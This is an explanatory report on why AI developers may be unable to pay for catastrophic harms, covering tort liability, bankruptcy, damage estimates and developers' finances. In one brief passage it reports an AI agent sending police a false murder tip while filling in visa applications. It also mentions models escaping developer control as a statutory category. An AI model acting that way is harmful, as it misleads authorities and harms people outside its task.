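# The gap between the damages of an AI catastrophe and what AI developers could pay

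## What does it mean that a developer cannot pay for the harm it causes?

People injured by a company can usually sue it for compensation, but how much they collect depends on how much the company has. This hardly matters for ordinary accidents, because the company or its insurer can pay, but it may matter a great deal for the most powerful AI systems. In *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil described an AI system that kills one million people. If a court found the developer liable and ordered it to compensate the families, the award would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so the families would receive only a fraction of it.

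The shortfall also affects the company's incentives before any harm occurs. Bankruptcy is the worst financial outcome it can face, whether its system kills one million people or two. Weil argues that once the possible harm is large enough to bankrupt the company, any further increase doesn't affect its financial interests. Economists and lawyers call this the judgment-proof problem, and they worked it out decades ago with drivers, chemical plants and nuclear power stations in mind.

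### Tort liability

Tort law lets an injured person claim money, called damages, from whoever caused the injury, even if the two never had a contract. Its two aims are to compensate victims and to deter harm, because someone who expects to pay for an accident has a reason to spend money on avoiding it. In *Solving the Judgment-Proof Problem*, Logue (1994) calls compensation the "insurance goal" of tort law, since a victim who can count on damages is in much the same position as one who has an insurance policy.

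Courts use one of two main standards to decide who must pay. Under negligence, the defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the injury. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful, so the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. American courts apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, which are uncommon and can do great harm even when done carefully. Weil's examples are blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

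The choice of liability standard matters for AI because following today's best practice may not be enough to make a system safe. On Weil's reading, negligence is the only clear route to a claim under current American law, and courts ask narrow questions in negligence cases. After a road accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed so large a car. By the same logic, a developer that ran the customary safety tests before release would probably owe nothing if a criminal then got past the model's safeguards and used it for an enormous internet fraud, even if the developer's engineers knew the safeguards were weak. Weil therefore wants courts to treat developing frontier AI as abnormally dangerous. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI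 Act, would also widen liability by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

Reforms of this kind settle which harms a developer owes money for. They do not give it any more money to pay with.

### Limited liability and bankruptcy

A company is a legal person separate from its owners, and limited liability means they can lose only what they invested. Someone who bought $1,000 of shares in an AI developer could lose the $1,000, but a victim of the developer's system cannot claim the shareholder's house or savings. Courts sometimes make an exception, called "piercing the corporate veil", and require a shareholder, which may be a parent corporation, to pay for the company's torts.

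When a company owes more than it has, bankruptcy keeps its creditors from competing to collect first. A judge supervises the business, halts the lawsuits against it and eventually approves a division of its value among its creditors. Lenders with a claim on particular assets, such as a bank with a mortgage on a data center, collect from those assets first. Accident victims normally have no such claim, so the amount available to them can be much smaller than the company's total assets.

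The asbestos supplier Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982. The law professor Richard Epstein, writing while the case was under way, counted about 16,500 claims against it, with 500 more arriving each month. The average claim cost more than $40,000, so the pending claims alone came to some $660 million. Conservative estimates put all present and future claims at over $2 billion, while the company's net worth before subtracting the claims was just over $1 billion. On those figures, claimants could hope for about half of what the company owed them, unless its later earnings made up the rest. Asbestos disease emerges slowly, so a company has years to keep earning, which it might not have after a sudden catastrophe.

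### The judgment-proof problem

A party is judgment-proof when it cannot fully pay the damages it is liable for. Some lawyers use the term only for people with no assets, but Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, used it in this wider sense, which is now usual in economics. Even a large enterprise can be judgment-proof in this sense if the harm is big enough. Shavell gives the examples of explosions, oil spills, and drugs with adverse side effects.

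An uninsured firm worth $10 pays $10 and has nothing left whether it causes $10 of harm or $1,000. In the second case, the other $990 falls on the victims. The firm therefore has no financial reason to prefer the smaller accident, and a measure that cut the harm from $1,000 to $500 would spare other people $500 but save the firm nothing. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million, which may decide to build a nuclear plant that could cause losses in the billions just because its own expected penalty is limited to its assets.

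In symbols, let D stand for the damages and W for the firm's ability to pay, which is the most that claimants could collect from it, including its insurance. The loss from liability is then

min(D, W),

the smaller of the two. This is truncated liability: the bill rises dollar for dollar with the harm until D reaches W, and stays flat from there on. (Where the firm has a policy, its insurer bears part of the bill and aims to recover the expected cost through premiums.) The formula covers only the money that changes hands because of liability. Managers also have consciences, reputations and a fear of prison, and shareholders can lose more than victims collect if customers desert the company after an accident. But a share price cannot fall below zero either.

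A firm deciding on precautions does not know which accident will happen, if any, so it has to weigh expected harm, which is the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. The uncollectable share is the fraction of expected harm that escapes liability because it lies above W. Suppose the $10 firm has a 10% chance each year of doing $10 of harm and a 1% chance of doing $1,000. The small accident contributes $1 to expected harm and the large one $10, for a total of $11. The firm expects to pay $1 for the small accident and 10 cents for the large one, or $1.10 in total. The remaining $9.90, or 90% of the expected harm, is uncollectable, even though the firm would pay in full for ten of every eleven accidents.

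Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. Theory alone cannot settle this, because it is a claim about probabilities and sums of money. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that for firms with considerable assets, the limit on what they can pay is relevant only to large catastrophes. A developer that can easily pay for copyright violations and faulty advice is not judgment-proof for those harms, even if it could not pay for a disaster.

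The first economic treatment of the problem was Summers (1983), *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant*, a law review comment. It modeled injurers who are indifferent to risk and cannot buy liability insurance. Shavell, who had drafted an early version of his own paper before the comment came out, included insurance in his model. He also separated two decisions that a cap on losses can distort: whether to take up a risky activity and how much care to take in it. In his model, injurers with too few assets take too little care, though the problem is less marked under negligence than under strict liability. Shavell credits a 1970 book by Guido Calabresi with the point that people who have little to lose have little reason to insure.

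In 2024 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote to California lawmakers about a bill on frontier AI. The company preferred deterrence to enforcement before any harm, and proposed "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes". Weil broadly agreed, but objected that this cannot work for the largest catastrophes, because the damages would exceed anything the company or its insurers could pay. Weil would instead add punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have gone much worse. The objection does not apply to disasters that are serious but that the developer can still pay for. In those cases the threat of a lawsuit works as Anthropic described, provided that victims can win.

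Victims often cannot collect damages for reasons unrelated to the developer's wealth. The chain of causes may be too long to prove, or the catastrophe may have left no working courts. The defendant may also be a government or a foreign company with no local assets, as Weil notes in *The limits of liability* (2024). *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, explains why escaping liability in these ways differs from being unable to pay. A firm that avoids half of all lawsuits still pays, on average, 50 cents for each extra dollar of harm, so it has some reason to limit the damage, while a firm whose damages already exceed its means pays nothing for the extra dollar.

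### Unpaid victims and weak incentives

Tort law aims to compensate victims and deter harm, and an injurer's inability to pay can defeat both aims. Victims receive less than they are owed (undercompensation), and the firm takes too few precautions (underdeterrence). These failures often occur together, and discussions of AI liability sometimes conflate them, but a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

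Suppose the $10 firm causes $1,000 of harm and the treasury pays the missing $990, so that every victim is fully compensated. The firm still loses only $10, so it has no more reason to take care than before. Shavell discusses other arrangements that protect victims in this way, such as the insurance motorists buy against uninsured drivers and public funds that pay judgments when the injurer cannot. These can be well worth having, but they put none of the injurer's own money at risk.

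Victims can be undercompensated even when the firm is not underdeterred. Suppose the firm can halve the yearly chance of the $1,000 accident, from 1% to 0.5%, and no other useful precaution exists. The measure reduces expected harm by $5, but it reduces the firm's own expected loss by only 5 cents, because the firm can pay only $10. If the measure costs 3 cents, the firm will take it. The accident may still happen, and its victims will still collect only $10 of their $1,000. If the measure cost $1 instead, the firm would turn it down, even though it would prevent $5 of expected harm.

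A regulator who compels the right precautions, or a charge on risk paid to the state, can also lead to proper care while leaving victims unpaid. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could cause losses of up to several million dollars, but whose expected losses are only about $100,000 because an accident is unlikely. Its owner may well be able to afford $100,000 but not several million. If the owner had to pay the state $100,000 to operate, and the charge fell as the plant became safer, the incentive to take care would be about right. The victims of an accident would be no better off unless the state passed the money on to them.

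In Weil's case of a million deaths, compensation can support the families, and it matters to them whether they receive it, but it cannot restore the dead. A scheme that paid every claim in full without making the catastrophe less likely would therefore solve only the lesser part of the problem.

### Frontier developers

How far this applies depends on which companies could cause such a catastrophe, and state laws now set thresholds for which developers they cover. California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computational operations. Its most demanding duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to the National Law Review. New York has since aligned its own statute, the RAISE Act, with California's.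 The amendments take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

There are only a few leading American developers. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed safety commitments with the White House in September 2026. By December, the list in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, included SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, instead of xAI, his AI company. These firms range from very large companies that have long been profitable, such as Google, to much younger ones, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, so W differs greatly among them.

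The statutes count harms far smaller than a million deaths as catastrophic. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* gives the threshold as 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages. A developer with revenue just above $500 million would fall under California's strictest duties but might still be unable to pay for a $1 billion accident.

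## How large could the damages from an AI catastrophe be?

People who worry about AI have in mind disasters like a severe pandemic or the failure of a major payment system, which would cause far more than $1 billion in damage. No AI catastrophe of that size has happened, so estimates of the cost are based on hurricanes, COVID-19 and hypothetical cyberattacks. Some estimates cover damaged property, others cover lost output, and only a few include a monetary value for deaths.

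### The value of a statistical life

Damaged property is the easiest loss to value, because it has a market price or a repair bill. To value lost output, economists forecast a country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces in a year, with and without the disaster, and add up the difference over several years. Adding property damage to lost output can count the same loss twice, since a factory is worth roughly what it will earn.

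Deaths have no market price, so US agencies value them using the "value of a statistical life", which is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 for a safety measure that lowers their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. On average the measure would prevent one death, and together they would pay $14.2 million for it. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently uses that figure for analyses with a base year of 2025. The department used $9.1 million for 2012 and has since raised the figure in line with prices and incomes. The value of a statistical life doesn't measure what a person earns or what anyone would accept in return for certain death.

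Other analysts value a statistical life differently. The US health department's central figure for 2021 was $11.5 million, with a range of $5.4 million to $17.5 million, according to *Modeling the potential economic benefits of an oral SARS-CoV-2 vaccine*. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers chose a deliberately cautious $7 million in *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (2020).

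Analysts also disagree about whether the value placed on a life should depend on age. The Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed to value a child's death at twice the adult figure. W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who has long studied these values, objected that the approach has "no sound rationale", according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). Counting years of life lost instead of deaths lowers the total for a disease that mostly kills old people. The Institute for Progress' *Weighing the Cost of the Pandemic* (2022) valued each lost year of healthy life at about $500,000 and estimated a loss of $3.3 to $6.5 trillion from 1.1 to 1.4 million American deaths, or roughly $3 million to $5 million per death. A catastrophe that killed people of all ages would cost more per death by this method.

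### What courts and compensation funds pay

In wrongful-death cases, courts generally compensate surviving relatives for their own losses, mainly the dead person's financial support and companionship. Courts in most states award nothing for the loss of life itself. The death of a retired person without dependents may therefore lead to a small award, although the value of a statistical life is the same for that person as for anyone else.

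After the attacks of September 11, 2001, a federal fund paid the families of nearly 2,900 victims an average of about $2 million each, and in exchange they gave up the right to sue the airlines. Kenneth Feinberg, who ran the fund, based the awards largely on lost earnings and subtracted life insurance and pensions. The awards ranged from $250,000 to $7.1 million. Some payments for other deaths have been far higher. In 2003 Libya agreed to pay up to $10 million for each of the 270 people killed in the Lockerbie airliner bombing, and in 2025 a Chicago jury awarded more than $28 million to the family of one passenger who died in a Boeing 737 MAX crash.

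Weil's case of a million deaths comes to $14.2 trillion if each death is valued at the Transportation Department's figure, and about $2 trillion at the September 11 average. *Assessing the impact of one million COVID-19 deaths in America* (Silva, Goosby and Reid, 2023) valued those deaths at $3.57 trillion, using a method that combines national income growth with the value of the lives lost.

| Basis | Per death | One million deaths |
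|---|---|---|
| US Department of Transportation, 2025 | $14.2 million | $14.2 trillion |
| US health department, 2021, low to high | $5.4 to $17.5 million | $5.4 to $17.5 trillion |
| Cutler and Summers | $7 million | $7 trillion |
| Silva and colleagues | $3.57 million | $3.57 trillion |
| September 11 fund, average | about $2 million | about $2 trillion |

Nobody knows what courts would award for a million deaths. The Boeing verdict shows that an award can exceed the value of a statistical life, but a jury deciding one family's case does not have to consider a million others. A fund for so many families might well pay each one less than $2 million.

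Court awards can fall even further short of social cost when the loss is in output. American courts generally reject claims from businesses that lost income but suffered no injury or property damage. After a gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015 drove thousands of people from their homes, local businesses sued for lost income, and the California Supreme Court ruled against them in 2019. If courts treated AI accidents the same way, a developer whose system shut down a payment network would owe little to the shops that lost a week's sales.

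A developer's liability, min(D, W), depends on what courts award, but the amount worth spending on prevention depends on the social cost. If courts awarded $2 million for a death that costs society $14.2 million, even a developer that could afford every judgment would pay only about a seventh of the social cost, so its incentive to take care would be too weak.

### About $1 billion: the state laws

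California's thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion, apply to a single incident. Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an AI model must also have contributed materially to the harm in one of several ways. It must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

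The human and financial thresholds are fairly close in dollar terms, since 51 deaths at $14.2 million each come to $724 million. But legislators chose the thresholds to decide which risks developers must plan for and report, so the $1 billion is not a forecast of damages.

Cyberattacks can already cause losses of this size. In 2025 one stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for weeks, and Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated that it cost the British economy £1.9 billion. An AI agent that could break into a large manufacturer without human help might do similar damage. It is less clear whether such an attack would meet California's definition, because the statute counts damage to property and most of the loss in the Jaguar Land Rover case came from lost production.

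### Hundreds of billions: OpenAI's threshold and Hurricane Katrina

OpenAI uses the legal threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California and European rules. Its own standard, in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is much higher. That document defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get enough attention. At the Transportation Department's value per life, 5,000 deaths would cost $71 billion, and it would take about 14,000 to reach $200 billion, so an event could meet the casualty threshold well before the financial one. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026, so the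 definition may change.

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, uses Hurricane Katrina as a yardstick and argues that someone could use an AI system to attack infrastructure with even worse results. Katrina cost $125 billion at 2005 prices according to NOAA (2024), the US weather and ocean agency, or $201.3 billion after inflation according to AARP. NOAA's estimates leave out the value of lives lost. Katrina's roughly 1,400 deaths would add about $20 billion at today's value of a statistical life.

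The comparison is loose because a hurricane destroys houses and roads, while a cyberattack usually leaves them standing, and engineers can often restore service within days or weeks. Attacks that damage physical equipment, such as the transformers of a power grid, would be closer to Katrina. For purely digital attacks, *Extreme cyber-attack could cost as much as Superstorm Sandy* (Lloyd's, 2017) estimates losses of $53 billion from a hack that takes down a cloud provider and $28.7 billion from attacks on an operating system used by many businesses. Both estimates are below OpenAI's financial threshold, although businesses have come to depend much more on cloud computing since 2017.

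### Trillions: an attack on payment systems

A later study by the London insurance market Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies (Lloyd's, 2023) produced a much larger estimate. In its scenario, simultaneous, highly sophisticated attacks on several financial firms disrupt a major payment system, and the disruption spreads through the rest of the economy. The researchers modeled three levels of severity across 107 countries and calculated that the world would lose $2.2 trillion of GDP over five years in the mildest version and $16 trillion in the most extreme. The widely quoted $3.5 trillion is the probability-weighted average of all three, and $1.1 trillion of it falls on the United States.

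The scenario doesn't depend on AI, but AI could make such an attack easier. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the company's model Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* (Kahn, 2026) relays an Axios report that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Kahn notes that Axios named no specific sources.

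The Lloyd's figure should estimate social cost about equally well whether people or AI systems carry out the attack, since the loss of payments harms the economy either way. It is a much worse guide to what courts would award, because nearly all of it is lost output spread over more than a hundred countries, and businesses with no damaged property of their own would bear much of that loss.

### About $16 trillion: a pandemic

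OpenAI treats engineered disease as one of the gravest risks from AI. A model reaches its "Critical" threshold for biology if it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new pathogen, or can do the whole job itself using laboratory equipment. OpenAI warns that spreading the ability to create such pathogens could kill millions of people. COVID-19 is the obvious benchmark for what such an outbreak would cost.

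Cutler and Summers arrived at $16.1 trillion for the United States by adding four losses, and Cutler and Summers's *Appendix to “The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus”* shows the arithmetic:

- Lost output came to $7.6 trillion, the difference between the Congressional Budget Office's forecasts before and after the pandemic began, over about a decade.
- Deaths came to $4.4 trillion, from a forecast of 625,000 deaths at $7 million each.
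- Long-term illness came to $2.6 trillion. The authors expected 3.2 million people to survive severe disease, assumed that a third of them would have lasting complications, and valued each case at 35% of $7 million.
- Anxiety and depression came to $1.6 trillion, from 79 million additional sufferers at $20,000 each for one year.

The total depends heavily on the value placed on a life. Using the Transportation Department's 2020 figure of $11.6 million would have raised the estimate to about $21 trillion. The estimate was also a forecast, made in October 2020, and much of it turned out to be wrong. When the Institute for Progress repeated the exercise in 2022, deaths had already passed one million, but lost output was only $1.3 to $2.4 trillion, partly because of government stimulus. The institute estimated more harm to mental health and also counted the disruption of schooling and some costs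 of the relief programs. Its total was again about $16 trillion, with a range of $10 to $22 trillion. The two totals therefore agree partly by luck, though both studies put the cost above $10 trillion.

Lloyd's (2024) modeled a future pandemic and estimated $13.6 trillion in lost output over five years, with a range from $7.3 to $41.7 trillion. The $13.6 trillion estimate is close to the Cutler and Summers total, but it covers the whole world and excludes the monetary value of lives lost.

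An AI-assisted pandemic could be worse than COVID-19 or much milder. Friedman points out that an AI system might help someone release a virus that is both more contagious and more deadly. But a new pathogen might spread poorly, and governments might contain it faster. If a human attacker released the virus, a court would have to decide how much of the harm to assign to the developer. More than half of the Cutler and Summers total is lost output and mental illness in the wider population, and victims would find it very hard to collect damages for these losses.

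### Extinction

Some AI researchers fear that an AI system could escape human control and eventually kill everyone, or that people could use AI to create weapons capable of doing so. At $14.2 million per life, the deaths of all 8.2 billion people would amount to $116 quadrillion in damages, or about a thousand years of the world's present output.

There are good reasons to distrust this number. The value of a statistical life is meant for small changes in risk, and extinction is the largest change possible. Most people who would pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death could not pay 100,000 times as much, or $14.2 million, to avoid certain death. The value used here is also American, and people in poorer countries can pay less for safety. Using lower values for them would shrink the total, but many people would object to treating their deaths as a smaller loss.

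Whether to count future generations is a still larger source of disagreement, and economics cannot settle it. Extinction is at least as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive and the end of whatever they cared about, but the loss could be many times greater if the people who would otherwise have been born also count. In *Catastrophe* (2004), the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner used $600 trillion as a very conservative figure for the cost of human extinction, nearly 200 times less than the simple multiplication gives.

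The damage figure chosen for human extinction matters when deciding how much to spend on preventing it, but doesn't affect a developer's liability, because nobody would survive to sue.

### Losses so far and reasons for doubt

Losses that insurers can trace to AI have been small. Martin Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* that AI ranks second among businesses' concerns in the insurer Allianz's annual risk survey, but is not among the top 20 causes in its claims data. Allianz attributes much of this gap to record-keeping. Insurers file AI losses under cyber, product liability or directors' liability, and companies often don't know that an employee was using AI. Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's work on AI claims, called the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but losses that insurers haven't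 traced to AI are hard to use as evidence.

Events in 2026 illustrate the difficulty of measuring the damage AI causes. Kahn describes an Anthropic agent that tried to fill in US visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. AI was clearly responsible, but the applications were incomplete and the tip went to spam, so there was little harm. In November, a Microsoft outage caused insured losses of between $100 million and $700 million, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). These should not be counted as AI losses without evidence that AI caused the outage. The article links AI to faster and larger cyberattacks. The rise in attacks alongside advances in AI suggests a connection, but it does not show how much of the damage would have happened anyway.

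Past cyberattacks also give reason to doubt the trillion-dollar scenarios. NotPetya, malware that spread worldwide from Ukraine in 2017, was among the most expensive attacks ever, and the White House put its cost at about $10 billion. The Lloyd's average is 350 times that. The Record's *Lloyd’s of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* reports that the researchers themselves thought such an attack unlikely, and that British government research had reached a similar conclusion about a catastrophic attack on the financial system.

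The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a powerful model does not lead directly to a disaster. They expect organizations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes would be dangerous, which leaves time to find and correct problems. They also think society can still defend itself, for example by securing computer networks, even if it can't stop people from misusing a model.

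These objections are more about how likely AI is to cause an enormous loss than about how large a loss can be. COVID-19, which AI did not cause, cost the United States trillions of dollars, so a loss of that size is possible. The objections are stronger for cyberattacks, where nothing close to the Lloyd's scenario has ever happened. But that record comes from a period when attackers had weaker tools. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable of posing severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity less than a year and a half later.

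## What could a developer pay from its own assets?

A developer facing claims for hundreds of billions of dollars would have to pay with cash, investments it could sell quickly, and whatever it could get by selling the rest of the company. News reports usually describe AI companies by a much larger number, their market capitalization, which is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. For the biggest developers, market capitalization exceeds what they could pay by more than a trillion dollars.

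### Cash, debt and market value

Anthropic's accounts are the easiest to examine, because a company must publish its finances before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic published its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, but *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised.

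The dates may explain the difference. The financial statements in the October filing ran only to June 30 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), and Anthropic added the third quarter in an amendment a week later. The amended filing showed $146.6 billion of liquidity on September 30 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), but that total includes an available credit line. The total is consistent with $131 billion in cash if the credit line makes up most of the other $15.6 billion. Victims could not count on the credit line, because loan agreements often let a lender refuse to lend once the borrower is in serious trouble.

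Share sales then nearly doubled the company's cash. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from its initial public offering (IPO) and $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (Anthropic 2026). Adding both to the $131 billion gives $248.6 billion, before bank fees and anything Anthropic has spent since September. Using Tully's figure instead of the $131 billion gives about $240 billion. The calculations below use a rounded $250 billion.

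Anthropic has borrowed relatively little. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) puts its debt at $6.2 billion. The company also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but most of that was not cash spent. Anthropic had issued convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can exchange for shares. The notes rose in value with the company, and accounting rules required Anthropic to record the increase as a loss. Its operations nearly broke even in the third quarter, with an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion.

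OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaks and press reports. Investors valued it at $1.25 trillion in November, when they invested $11 billion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). It held over $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March, according to *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026). It had no debt in June, according to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026).

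The March figure is out of date. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI was on track to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and had used only $3.7 billion by the end of March. If the November money were its only new funding, OpenAI would finish the year with about $43 billion. It may well have more, because its cash rose by only about $33 billion in the quarter when it closed a $122 billion funding round, and investors presumably had yet to pay in most of that money.

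The larger technology companies have other businesses and long records of profit. Kommersant's *После IPO Anthropic занял седьмое место среди самых дорогих компаний мира* (2026) ranks Anthropic seventh in the world by market value, at $1.8 trillion, on November 19, its first day of trading. Meta was not among the six companies above Anthropic, so it must have been worth less. The table's cash and debt figures for Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta are older. All three have been spending heavily on data centers, so they may now have less cash and more debt.

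| Developer | Cash and short-term investments, or latest funding | Debt | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about $250 billion (after the November 2026 IPO) | $6.2 billion (November 2026) | $1.5 trillion (IPO price) |
| OpenAI | over $73 billion (March 2026) | none (June 2026) | $1.25 trillion (private, November 2026) |
| Alphabet | $127 billion (December 2025) | $47 billion (December 2025) | $3.3 trillion (November 2026) |
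| Microsoft | $95 billion (June 2025) | $43 billion (June 2025) | $3.7 trillion (November 2026) |
| Meta | $82 billion (December 2025) | $59 billion (December 2025) | under $1.8 trillion (November 2026) |
| SpaceX, with xAI | raised $75 billion (June 2026 IPO) | – | $1.9 trillion (November 2026) |
| Mistral | raised €1.7 billion (September 2025) | – | €11.7 billion (private, September 2025) |
| Z.ai | raised about $560 million (January 2026 IPO) | – | about $6.6 billion (IPO price) |

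Mistral, in Paris, and Z.ai, in Beijing, release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Both companies may be worth much more now than these figures suggest, but they would still be tiny compared with Anthropic. The money from Z.ai's IPO would not cover one accident at California's $1 billion threshold. If smaller developers' models are less capable, those models are less likely to cause the largest catastrophes. But developers can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so they have fewer ways to limit the damage after something goes wrong.

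Anthropic's $250 billion would easily cover a $1 billion accident. A disaster as costly as Hurricane Katrina, at about $200 billion, would take most of it. The average loss in the Lloyd's payment-system scenario is $3.5 trillion, or 14 times Anthropic's $250 billion.

Anthropic also plans to spend its cash. It expects to pay more than $70 billion under its computing and other contracts in the year after September 2026, and Ortutay writes that it will probably use up its money quickly if it cannot raise more. Revenue will replace some of what it spends, but the amount available to victims still depends a good deal on when the catastrophe happens, and is near its highest just after a record share sale.

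### Why market value is not a fund for victims

At the IPO price, investors valued Anthropic at about six times its cash. The $1.25 trillion beyond its cash is mainly what they think its future profits are worth today. Nobody holds this money. When one investor sells Anthropic shares to another, the buyer pays the seller, not Anthropic.

A company can turn some of its market value into cash by issuing new shares, so W is far more than its cash in the bank when a harm leaves its business prospects intact. Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion causes $300 billion of damage, but its customers stay and its prospects are otherwise unchanged. It could sell new investors a fifth of the company for $300 billion and pay every victim in full. The old shareholders would be left with shares worth $1.2 trillion.

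A catastrophe would probably damage the developer's business. Regulators might order the developer to switch off the model that did the harm, which could be the one that earns most of its revenue. Customers might leave out of fear or disgust, and the best engineers might leave too. New investors would know that much of their money would go straight to victims. All of this would lower the share price just when the company needed to sell shares.

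The developer could try to sell its assets instead. The most likely buyers would be other AI companies, since few others need so many specialized chips or know how to use a frontier model. But the same event could hurt those companies too. Legislators might respond by restricting all frontier AI developers, and customers might doubt that other companies' models were any safer.

AI shares have already fallen together on news much milder than a catastrophe. In October they dropped after a report that OpenAI's revenue was much lower than investors had believed, according to a headline in Deutscher's article. In November technology shares had their biggest selloff since COVID, as investors foresaw an early end to the data center boom, according to a headline in Oreskovic (2026), *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. These falls make it hard to believe that a developer's rivals would be unaffected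 by a catastrophe, though they don't show how far prices would fall.

The companies also own parts of each other and buy from each other. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) reports that Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025 and recorded a $12.3 billion gain on its Anthropic holdings in a single quarter. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that one unnamed customer accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and that Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. If Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose part of its investment and SpaceX might lose about a third of its sales. Adding up these companies' market values would therefore overstate what the industry could pay, even if victims could reach that value.

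Market values also change much faster than the assets behind them. Anthropic's shares went from about $82 to more than $110 in the week to December 1, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). At the number of shares implied by the $1.5 trillion valuation, the rise added about $500 billion to the company's market value, twice its cash balance, but hardly changed a victim's chances of collecting. The initial valuation is also uncertain. Cirrone and Chu (2026), in *Anthropic’s $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills*, value the company at $200 billion less than most reports do, perhaps because they counted fewer of the shares that employees and others have a right to receive.

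A developer's market value is a better guide to what its shareholders could lose than to what it could pay victims. After a catastrophe, Anthropic's investors could lose up to $1.5 trillion even if victims collected only $200 billion.

### Payment in new shares and later earnings

US bankruptcy law allows a company to liquidate or reorganize. In a liquidation, under Chapter 7 of the Bankruptcy Code, a trustee sells the company's assets and divides the proceeds among the creditors. In a reorganization, under Chapter 11, the company keeps operating while it negotiates a plan with its creditors, and the plan can pay them partly in new shares or out of future profits. The old shareholders usually lose their stake, and the creditors become the new owners.

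This is a serious objection to measuring W by cash alone. If a developer's business survives, victims can take shares in it and hold them until prices recover, so they don't need to find a buyer while prices are low.

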